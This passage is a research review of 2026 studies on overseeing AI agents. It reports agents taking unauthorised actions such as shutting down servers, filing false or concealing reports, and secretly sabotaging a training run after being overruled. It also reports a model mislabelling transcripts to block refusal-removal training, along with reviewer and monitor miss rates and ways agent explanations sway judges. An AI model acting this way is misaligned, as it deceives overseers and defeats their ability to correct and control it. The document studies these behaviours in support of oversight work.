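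The privacy result is harder to dismiss, because that task offered no batch tool as a shortcut and agents still skipped the masking. Shin argues that training rewards what a model writes and ignores how it worked, so models follow procedures that produce good text, such as giving reasons. The results across the five tasks fit this explanation, but no experiment varied what training rewarded. In a small pilot, Shin trained two small models on examples of the right behaviour, and they then chose the right tool more often but completed the whole procedure no more often than before. The experiments also do not distinguish an agent that never meant to comply from one that agreed and then lost track of the instruction.

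Shin also argues that nobody can reliably detect the gap from an agent's text alone. The proof relies on a theorem that processing a message cannot add information about its source. The theorem is correct, but the text may already contain some of that information. If an agent accurately quotes a detail found only in file 40, it has probably opened file 40. Nine people read only the agents' text, and their majority verdict recognised none of 15 compliant sessions. Random guessing among the three available categories would have got about five right, so the readers seem to have been too suspicious.

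### Acting first and asking permission afterwards

*The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) provides better evidence about what agents know. It introduces 24 types of task, such as data exports, access rights and cloud costs. Each task has two versions that differ in one fact, such as a line of policy, which determines whether a critical action is authorised. The tools are simulated and do not block unauthorised actions. The agents ran on four open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

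In one episode, an agent had to bring a company's cloud bill below $5,000 a month. It looked up a group of servers and learned that another team had reserved them and that it was not allowed to stop them, but it stopped them anyway. It then asked for permission as if the servers were still running, and the owner refused. In its final report, the agent said it could not meet the target because permission had been denied, even though the servers were already off.

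The models differed in how often they broke a rule after reading the decisive fact and in how often they then reported falsely. The last column multiplies the two rates, assuming that a report follows every violation.

| Model | Episodes with a violation | False reports after a violation | False reports per 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 13% | 5% | About 7 |
| gpt-oss | 5% | 7% | About 4 |
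| Muse | 3% | 71% | About 21 |
| Qwen3.8 | 2% | 46% | About 9 |

A deployer who compared only violations would prefer Muse to Gemma-4, even though Muse misreported about three times as many.

Fayyazi and colleagues then examined 1,081 further violations by three of the models. When the agent had asked for permission after acting (a late request), 70% of reports were false, compared with 8% otherwise. Part of this gap is due to Muse, which made many of the late requests and reported falsely about 70% of the time with or without one. After adjustment for model and type of task, false reports were 2.8 times as likely when the agent had made a late request. Late requests were a much stronger warning sign in Gemma-4 and gpt-oss, though these models seldom made them.

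Late requests for approval also make the approval record misleading. The approver sees a routine question, and if they approve, the agent can cite that as authority, as Gemma-4 did in another episode. An auditor can detect this by comparing the time of the action with the time of the approval. If the bank received a payment at 10:02 and the manager approved it at 10:06, the payment was unauthorised when the agent made it.

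Forgetting explains few of these false reports. The agents had read the decisive fact before they acted, and when Fayyazi and colleagues showed them the true log before they reported, the share of false reports after a late request fell only from 80% to 71%. In the server episode, the agent acknowledged the unauthorised shutdown in its written reasoning just before it asked for permission. That comes close to establishing concealment, but the agent may have been confused, because after the refusal it wrote "So we cannot stop", as though the shutdown had never happened.

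The true rates of false reporting may be higher than those published. An AI judge labelled the reports, and an AI checker agreed with about nine in ten of its "false" verdicts in blind checks. In a separate audit of 19 reports that the judge had labelled candid, an AI checker rejected that label for ten.

### Forecasts from inside the model

Fayyazi and colleagues also tested whether a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, could predict a violation. They trained a weighted sum of activations to separate unauthorised actions from other actions, including the same actions when authorised. They measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen non-violation, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

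Just after the agent read the decisive fact, the forecast scored 0.58, which is barely useful. Just before the tool call it scored 0.94, but so did a monitor that read the agent's written reasoning. For false reports, activations scored 0.67 under ordinary conditions, and a classifier trained on the text did better, at 0.76. Activations had a clear advantage over the reasoning monitor when the prompt told the agent to keep permissions out of its reasoning (0.81 against 0.65).

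Reading activations takes almost no compute, but it requires access to the model's internals, which customers of most commercial models do not have. The forecast also wrongly flagged between 7% and 14% of authorised critical actions. At a rate of 10%, the purchasing firm would get about 40 false flags a day from its 400 high-risk calls.

The forecast worked best for preventing violations. In one arrangement, the first flagged action triggered an adjustment to the model's activations, and later flagged actions went to a simulated approver before they ran. Across three models, the share of test cases that ended in a misreported violation fell from 9.6% to 1.1%, mostly because there were fewer violations.

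Changing the report format was less dependable. With the evidence contract, Muse's rate of false reports fell from 80% to 31%, but gpt-oss's rose from 16% to 42% because it used the format to claim that it had complied. A format that works for failed tool calls may therefore increase false reports when the agent has broken a rule, so deployers should test it on their own agents first.

### Altered records and mislabelled transcripts

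Concealment is easiest to identify when the agent writes down its plan. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, looked for such cases in simulated workplaces. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to a planned training run, but its project lead overruled it. The model reasoned that it needed to "intervene subtly", then secretly changed the run so that the disputed step had no effect. It considered mentioning the change in its status report, decided not to, and reported a successful run. It disclosed the change only when the lead asked whether the run had used the approved files.

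A model's written reasoning does not always reflect why it acts, but here the stated plan is consistent with both the secret change and the omission. Gemini 3.1 Pro made covert changes in 11 of 20 runs and disclosed its interference in eight more. Of the other 11 models, only Kimi K2.6 acted covertly, in one of 20 runs. Direct questions do not always get truthful answers. In another version of the scenario, Gemini invented the expected results and sent a reviewer to the wrong file. The lead discovered the change only by comparing the files byte by byte.

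In another scenario, a founder who was closing his company asked an agent to remove a $35,000 payment to himself from a list of assets. GPT-5.5 did so and told him accurately what it had changed. An auditor comparing its report with the log would find no discrepancy, although the altered file would mislead investors. DeepSeek V4 tampered with records in all 20 runs of this scenario, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. To catch this, an auditor needs the earlier version of the file or a counterparty's record of the payment.

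The third case gives the clearest evidence of motive. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label transcripts in which another AI model had refused an instruction, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When told that transcripts with this label would be used to train the refusal out of future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74% of 90 calls. When told that this would happen to transcripts labelled "compliant" instead, it gave the wrong label in 3%. The transcripts were the same, so the stated consequence must have caused the difference, and this conclusion does not depend on the model's own explanation of its choice.

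Offering an option to decline reduced the wrong labels, but Claude models still gave them in 4% to 27% of calls. In the original test, models from other companies mislabelled far less often, at 1% to 14%, but Lynch and colleagues had picked transcripts about matters that Claude models tend to treat as morally important. In a longer task, Claude Opus 4.6 described a refusal accurately in its written report and then labelled it "compliant".

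### From staged tasks to ordinary work

These experiments measure how agents behave when they face specific difficulties, so the rates do not carry over directly to ordinary use. Jha and colleagues found only three unsafe behaviours in 406 successful runs without a fault. If the purchasing agent met such a fault in one in 50 tasks and behaved unsafely in 65% of those, these faults would lead to unsafe behaviour in 1.3% of its tasks. Smyth and colleagues made their reviews long and scattered the evidence across files partly because simpler tasks did not reliably produce overclaiming. Lynch and colleagues searched for failures, so their figures cannot show how common they are in real use.

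Staged tasks can also make agents look better than they are, if they behave well because they suspect a test. Lynch and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used an older scenario and suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test. The model's rate of blackmail rose from 0% to about 7%.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.6% of these episodes, the agent had reported its own work inaccurately, for example by claiming that tests had passed when they had not. That is about 3,600 episodes, or one for every six sessions, although some sessions contained several.

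The count covers only problems that developers noticed and complained about in the chat, so it probably understates how often agents misreport. The developers had also chosen to make their logs public and may not be typical. In about half of the self-reporting episodes, the cause was not clear from the conversation, so this method cannot distinguish error from concealment.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, episodes became rarer per developer message, but a growing share of them involved self-reporting problems. Tang and colleagues found no statistically significant rise in that share within code editors or command-line tools separately, so a shift towards command-line agents may explain part of the trend. Of all episodes, 90.5% wasted effort or reduced trust without damaging a system. However, the developer was usually present to object, whereas a manager using a purchasing agent may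 not read its summary until the evening.

A deployer can estimate how often its own agent's statements are false. If the purchasing firm checks 300 randomly chosen statements from past summaries against its log and the bank's record and finds none false, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% are false.

### What weight a self-report can bear

Auditors should check an agent's statement that it finished a task, followed a procedure or had permission against another record, and treat the statement as unproven if no record supports it. They should not take the absence of an unsafe action from an agent's report as evidence that it didn't happen, because agents left out many unsafe actions.

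Trusting an agent's admission of failure is less safe than trusting a person's. Auditors usually trust admissions more than assurances because people seldom invent their own failures, but the agent that stopped the servers falsely reported a failure. An admission is a good reason to investigate, but it is not enough to establish what happened.

Self-reports are still useful for finding evidence. The firm can require the agent to give a bank reference for each payment and an approval number for each exception, and have software look them up. "Paid invoice 881, reference B-7731" is much quicker to check than "all invoices processed correctly".

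When an agent's statement is false, the auditor should record the mismatch without calling it a lie, unless there is evidence that the agent knew it was false. The remedy depends on the likely cause. If a tool returned bad data, the firm can repair the tool. If the agent claims work it has not done, software can count the completed items before accepting the report. If the transcript shows the agent planning to hide a payment, the firm should suspend the agent's bank credential and check its earlier payments against the bank's record.

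## Experiments on human and AI reviewers

Even a complete log is useful only if the reviewer notices what is wrong in it. Suppose a manager lets the purchasing agent send summary totals, but not individual invoices, to the firm's accountant. The agent builds a file called report.csv from individual invoices and, several steps later, asks to send it to the accountant. The request itself looks harmless, because the agent may send files and the accountant is an approved recipient. The log contains everything the reviewer needs to refuse the request, but the information is spread over several entries.

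### People approving actions

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, some of them much like this one. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Violations approved | Legitimate requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
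| Short description of the action | 55% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| The exact tool call as well | 43% | 10% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and full log as well | 33% | 13% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with related steps linked | 24% | 14% | 33 seconds |

The instructions and the log helped a good deal, but people took more than twice as long and still approved a third of the violations. The last screen linked the relevant log entries and stated their combined effect, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, but added no new facts. Its advantage over the plain log is uncertain. The adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points in its favour, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When a violation depended on several steps, people approved 7 of 30 with either screen.

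At 39 seconds each, one person could review the purchasing firm's 400 high-risk calls in a little over four hours. That person might well miss more than a third of the violations, because far fewer than half of real requests are violations and it is hard to stay alert for something rare.

People who are not software specialists did no better in a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 of them supervise an agent that proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Those who decided on every action approved 40% of this overreach and refused about 6% of the actions the task required. Approval of overreach depended heavily on the action, with about 88% allowing an unrequested call to the airport and 21% allowing a public post saying that the user was travelling. Some approvals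 may not be mistakes, since a traveller might welcome the call.

Fewer prompts did not make people stricter. A second group saw only ten prompts each because an AI model handled the other actions, and this group approved 46% of the overreach. A third group wrote standing rules in advance but mostly chose "ask me", then approved 67% of the overreach that the rules sent back to them. The third group's result is less comparable because Yan recruited some of its members later and each member's own rules determined which actions they saw.

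Eighteen actions are far too few to test fatigue, and most of the evidence on reviewing large numbers of actions comes from people's reports. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when they were tired or short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) connects user review to 105 of 290 reports of agents damaging files, and in 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval. Neither source gives a miss rate for tired reviewers.

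### People checking finished work

Reviewers who check work afterwards can take more time, but they have to decide what to check. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not detect. Participants knew the tests covered only basic functions.

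They left 43 of 71 such defects unresolved, a miss rate of 61%. In 34 of those 43 cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Few of them had simply trusted the tests:

| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk that followed from the requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised what the evidence meant | 30 |
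| Fixed the defect | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes. The largest loss came from checking the wrong thing. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example didn't reveal the error, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero.

Beginner programmers resolved 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, though some of the extra time presumably went into the repair.

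Feedback may help reviewers resolve more defects. After participants saw their results for the first three tasks, the share they resolved rose from 28% to 51%. They checked no more often than before, but they chose better what to check. A visible failure may also make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is merely suggestive. The result fits Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument, cited by Dissanayake and colleagues, that automation turns people into supervisors while taking away the practice they need to step in.

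A better display does not necessarily help reviewers catch more wrong answers. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology firm to judge an agent's answers to questions it had researched online, with a soft limit of five minutes per answer. They judged 73% correctly with a standard transcript and 77% with a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The published averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the small gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers. When people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 3.6 out of 7 with the standard transcript and 4.8 with the new display.

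People may oversee agents better if they get involved earlier. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, 16 people who could intervene at each step found errors that a later review would have missed. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a more limited benefit among 48 people supervising agents on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions when supervision centred on a plan, but people were not correspondingly better at stopping the ones that still occurred. Being involved at every step also takes time.

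### What AI reviewers catch

At the leading AI companies, AI models already do most of the first reading of agent activity, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). How well they review it depends greatly on what they are shown. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted single faults in a simulated support agent's transcripts and had a fairly small model review the transcripts. Four types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. When the reviewer saw only the customer's request and that reply, it flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type.

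Despite those figures, the reviewer had detected nothing. Its input was identical with and without the fault, so it flagged the clean versions equally often. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged every fault of these four types and none of 100 clean transcripts. The support desk was a simple, fully scripted environment, so a deployer should not expect perfect scores elsewhere. The comparison still shows that a miss rate means little without a false alarm rate from similar clean records.

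On less tidy material, AI reviewers still miss fewer problems than the people in the studies above, though the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), an AI reviewer and a person independently looked for invented information in 224 transcripts of agents doing industrial work. The AI reviewer missed 8% of the cases the person had identified, and about 20% of its flags were false. In ordinary traffic, where violations are rarer, a larger share of flags would be false. Hossain and colleagues also tested a monitor that tracks which data went into each file. It detected 89% of 120 violations. For one agent, using the monitor to block actions cut the share of unsafe effects that went through from 43% to 5%.

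*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 22 models detected misbehaviour in 3,010 samples of answers, code and reasoning, half of which contained it. Models that missed less misbehaviour generally raised more false alarms. Extra training on easily constructed examples of misbehaviour helped mainly with similar cases, and not reliably with new ones.

AI reviewers have particular trouble noticing omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that they were much worse at finding omissions from clinical notes than errors in them, and that five kinds of remedy failed to fix this. In an earlier study of AI-drafted patient messages, physicians caught only a quarter to a third of planted problems, but they caught omissions about as often as errors. An AI reviewer that looks for skipped steps should therefore have a list of the steps, so that it can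 check for each one in turn.

Instructions also affect how thoroughly an AI reviewer checks. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) ran 540 sessions in which a model checked AI-drafted financial briefs. The model was told that each lookup took 3 minutes and each missed error wasted 10 hours. Checking a whole brief took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile when the error rate exceeded 4.5% (27/600). The model checked more when it learned that errors were more common, but it used partial checks too little. A deployer should therefore tell an AI reviewer how often the agent errs and how much harm a missed error would do.

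### When the agent explains itself

An agent's account of its own work can mislead an AI reviewer even when the evidence beside it is accurate. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) rewrote the agent's reasoning in 800 transcripts of web tasks, leaving its actions and the screenshots unchanged. False claims of progress made two of the reviewing models, GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V, pass failed tasks 20 to 30 percentage points more often. Warning reviewers not to trust the reasoning reduced the effect from 27 points to 18 for GPT-4o, and from 7.5 to 3 for two models that were more resistant. These models are now old, and newer ones may be harder to mislead.

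Letting the audited model reply after the first verdict can have a similar effect. Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes 150 borderline cases in which one model made a decision and another audited it. The evidence always fell slightly short of what the policy required. In 12% of cases, the auditor first objected, then accepted the decision after the other model explained itself without offering new evidence. Reminding the auditor to stay independent cut this to 4%. When the first model could not reply, the auditor wrongly passed none of 25 cases. A true rate of 12% would produce that result by chance only about 4% of the time, but this was a single small test.

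Agents that review other agents' requests show the same pattern. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), the reviewing agent approved the request in 27% of transcripts without a false claim and in 40% to 44% of those with one. The transcripts may also have differed in other ways, so the false claims may not explain the whole gap.

A deployer can reduce this influence by having the reviewer judge the tool calls and their results before it sees the agent's explanation. Strange Loop Canon suggests that an objection should then stand unless the agent supplies the missing evidence, or the reviewer withdraws the requirement and says why. The essay acknowledges that this would sometimes rule out a good argument that relies on facts already in the record.

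### How much a second reviewer adds

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of violations. If their errors are independent, together they miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If they miss exactly the same violations, together they still miss 20%.

Real pairs fall somewhere in between. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* gives a formula for two reviewers who both have miss rate *p*, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

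*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine AI judges. At that correlation, two reviewers who each miss 20% of problems would together miss about 10%.

Larger panels have the same problem. A panel of *n* reviewers with equal pairwise correlation ρ is equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item in the whole test.

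*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* grades an audit's independence from 0 to 3 in three respects. It uses "substrate" to mean the technical components a system depends on, including its model, tools and safeguards.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | Substrate shared with the agent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | Same model, instructions and tools | The agent's own account |
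| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Different model version, but shared tools or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the deployer pays | Different model family, vendor and tools | Signed records with hashes held by an outside witness |
| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator, that appoints and pays the auditor | No shared model, plus fixed checks that anyone can rerun | Records from secure hardware that proves which code ran |

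The overall grade is the lowest of the three, so an auditor appointed by a regulator still gets 0 if it uses the agent's own model to read the agent's account.

The worked case, which is an analysis and not an experiment, concerns an agent that matches purchase orders, invoices and delivery records and flags exceptions. It compares audits for four faults: a misleading supplier note that makes the agent drop an exception, a duplicate invoice with a changed payee, an operator's later edits to the log, and secret coordination between the agent and an auditing agent.

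In one version, an internal team uses a second agent from the same model family and reads the provider's logs. The audit gets grades of 1, 0 and 1, so its overall grade is 0. The model's assumptions are that 90% of the agents' misses have a shared cause and that the team reports 60% of what it finds. The second agent therefore catches about 9.9% of what the first one missed, and the team reports about 5.9% of those misses for the first two faults. It reports none for the other two, because the logs would not reveal them.

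In another version, an outside firm uses a different vendor's model, a fixed program for matching invoices, and records from secure hardware. The firm reports each fault at least 77.3% of the time. The program finds the duplicate invoice because it makes the same comparison every time, regardless of any model's output.

These percentages depend heavily on assumed values. The 5.9% could be from 2.0% to 15.7%, and the 77.3% falls to 45.8% under a less generous view of model diversity. The ordering is more robust. In the analysis, an internal team with a different model and secure records does much better than an outside firm that uses the agent's own model (51.6% against 8.9% in the worst case). A person who redoes a check shares no software with the agent, but may still find the same cases difficult.

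### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Adding reviewers can also leave nobody responsible for the overall result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how to balance the two goals.

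The teams' programs caught fewer cases. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, about 35 for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 or less for two weaker models. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap (3 points) and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A deployer therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even of the same team on another task.

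On the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program on real data, to discover that it would harm patients, and to try to fix the harm once they had seen it. These behaviours accounted for most of the gap in scores. Across all models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher after adjusting for the behaviours. The link was weaker on the news task. The AI model that labelled the behaviours had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its labels, although it had to support each label with a quotation from the transcript.

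Srinivasan and colleagues tried giving each coder a dedicated reviewer, having the coders review one another, and having the manager review everything. None of these consistently closed the gap, even when reviewers were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. Making one coder the safety lead, responsible for the finished program and with authority to change any file, worked better, though not with every model. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager. All the models were from Anthropic's Claude family, so other companies' models may behave differently.

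The purchasing firm should likewise name someone who checks the day's payments as a whole and can stop them.

### Matching reviewers to checks

Reviewers agree much more on narrow questions than on broad ones. In *SecondChance* (2026), two people and an AI model answered six specific questions about each of ten agent conversations, such as whether the user had agreed to a change before the agent made it. All three gave the same 60 answers, but the sample was tiny and the two people had co-written the paper. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) had reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics judge whether agents' analyses contained major errors. They agreed only weakly, scoring 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and an AI reviewer matched the majority on 28 of 40 analyses. *CoworkerBench* (2026) reports that an AI judge with explicit checks agreed with a human reviewer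 more often than two human reviewers agreed with each other, although the two figures come from different sets of runs.

For the purchasing firm, this suggests the following division of work:

| Question | Suitable reviewer |
|---|---|
| Does each payment match an order, an invoice and a bank entry? | Software with fixed rules |
| Did each step follow a written rule? | An AI model from a different family, reading tool calls and results |
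| Did the agent skip a required step? | Software, or an AI model with a list of the steps |
| Was the choice of supplier sensible? | A buyer who knows the market, with a second opinion on large orders |
| Do permitted actions add up to something forbidden? | A named person with authority to stop them, helped by software that links the steps |

The firm should measure its own reviewers too, because published miss rates come from other tasks. It could take 50 transcripts that it has checked thoroughly, plant one violation in a copy of each, and mix all 100 into the reviewers' usual work. If a reviewer flags 40 of the altered copies and 5 of the originals, its miss rate is 20% and its false alarm rate is 10%. If it flags 30 of each, it is not distinguishing the altered copies from the originals.

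The firm can then use the miss rate to adjust its sample sizes. To be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of transcripts contain a violation, the reviewer must find no violations in about 59 transcripts if they miss nothing, or about 119 if they miss half of all violations, according to *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026).

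## Production data and surveys: how organisations oversee agents now

Each volunteer in those experiments saw at most 18 requests to approve or refuse. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic, and can face dozens of such requests in a day. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published data on everyday use of their agents. The figures mostly describe software work, and each company is reporting on products it sells.

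### Approval in everyday use

Claude Code originally asked users for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the company's later article *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If 99 commands in 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 99%. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes but only 3% of individual requests, which is somewhat better evidence of carelessness. The comparison is still loose, because people often reject a plan just to get a different approach.

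Users also approve fewer individual actions as they gain experience. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the agent's work between two messages from the user.) They may have moved from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. Another possible explanation is that users who have turned off approval prompts can only object by interrupting.

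The approval rate leaves out every command that ran without a prompt. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to cover almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts bypassed. If an organisation says a developer approves every command, an auditor should ask how many commands ran without a prompt.

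### One dangerous command among many

These figures can't give a miss rate, because nobody knows how many of the approved commands were harmful. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about approvals. Anthropic also tried the same commands on auto mode, in which a monitor decides in place of the user. The published totals imply these results:

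| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. If an objection from either had been enough to stop a command, the two together would have caught 89.6%, so adding the testers to auto mode would have made almost no difference.

The study also gives a miss rate for tired reviewers, which the smaller experiments could not. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length.

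Real users may do better than the testers, who had no code or data of their own at risk. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people using the simplest screen refused 45% of violations, but judging requests was their only task and violations were common. The 13.6% figure is probably closer to the rate for someone busy with other work. Anthropic's comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it does not measure which reviewer would stop more harmless ones. The company also has a commercial interest in the result, since it promotes auto mode as a way to get more work out of its product.

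### What auto mode lets through

Auto mode's monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the monitor so that they cannot lead it to a bad decision. It also hides the results of tool calls, which may contain hostile instructions. As a result, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the monitor can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

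Some calls skip the monitor, including file reads and edits inside the project folder. For the others, a fast first stage answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. A slower second stage then reasons about whatever the first has flagged, and can clear it. Anthropic's first published tests compared the first stage alone with the full system:

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
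|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic staff | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Attempts missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more of the dangerous actions through. At the same rates, the two stages together would wrongly block about 80 of the 20,000 calls the purchasing firm's agent makes each day, compared with 1,700 for the first stage alone.

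In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorised by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not authorised it to overwrite the project's history.

The 17% miss rate is based on about nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 52 actions all came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the test set excluded violations that nobody noticed. Unnoticed violations may be harder for a monitor to catch too.

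In later tests, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic strengthened the monitor in response, and the share of these attacks that the monitor missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic cautions against treating 7% as the miss rate for real traffic.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The comparison could reverse across all sessions. For example, if the software flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, there would be about 6.3 harmful sessions per 10,000 with manual approval and 7.2 with auto mode. Users may also choose different modes for different kinds of work.

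Auto mode became the default for individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its apps. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Many new sessions will record decisions by a monitor but no approval from a person, so an organisation's log should label monitor decisions and human approvals differently.

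### How developers monitor their own agents

AI developers also deploy agents with wide access. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the company would once have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but such access is now routine.

OpenAI reported in 2026 that it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. The monitor, a version of GPT-5.4, read everything the agent saw and did, including its written reasoning. People reviewed the more serious cases within 30 minutes. Over five months the system covered tens of millions of transcripts, according to IT Brief UK. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation triggered the highest level. The behaviour OpenAI found included working around restrictions and trying to upload files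 to the public internet.

If the system covered 30 million transcripts, there was about one moderate alert per 30,000 transcripts. The rate of actual violations could be higher or lower. As evidence of effectiveness, OpenAI says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately. If there were 30 such reports, catching them all would put the miss rate below about 10% with 95% confidence, but only for the kind of misbehaviour that employees notice.

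The unmonitored 0.1% came mainly from custom or local setups. Out of 30 million transcripts, that would be 30,000, and an auditor should not assume they resemble the rest. The 99.9% coverage also applied only to coding work and did not extend to the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI later listed "universal monitoring of full trajectories" among its protections for internal use of GPT-6 Astra and similar models.

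A low alert rate may not last when the model changes. In tests of coding agents, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended.

Anthropic's coverage was more uneven. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's reading of the company's 186-page report, lists how much internal traffic its monitors read after the fact:

| Internal traffic | Share that a monitor reads |
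|---|---|
| Responses with extended reasoning from common agent software | All |
| Tool calls with significant effects from common coding agents | 25% |
| Other responses with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

For the first and third rows, the monitor receives only the model's response, not the prompt. A second round of filtering removes false alarms and leaves about 50 transcripts a week for researchers to read.

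If a monitor reads only 0.2% of traffic, about 1,500 violations would have to occur for it to have a 95% chance of reading even one. According to the commentary, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all occurred in traffic with this level of coverage.

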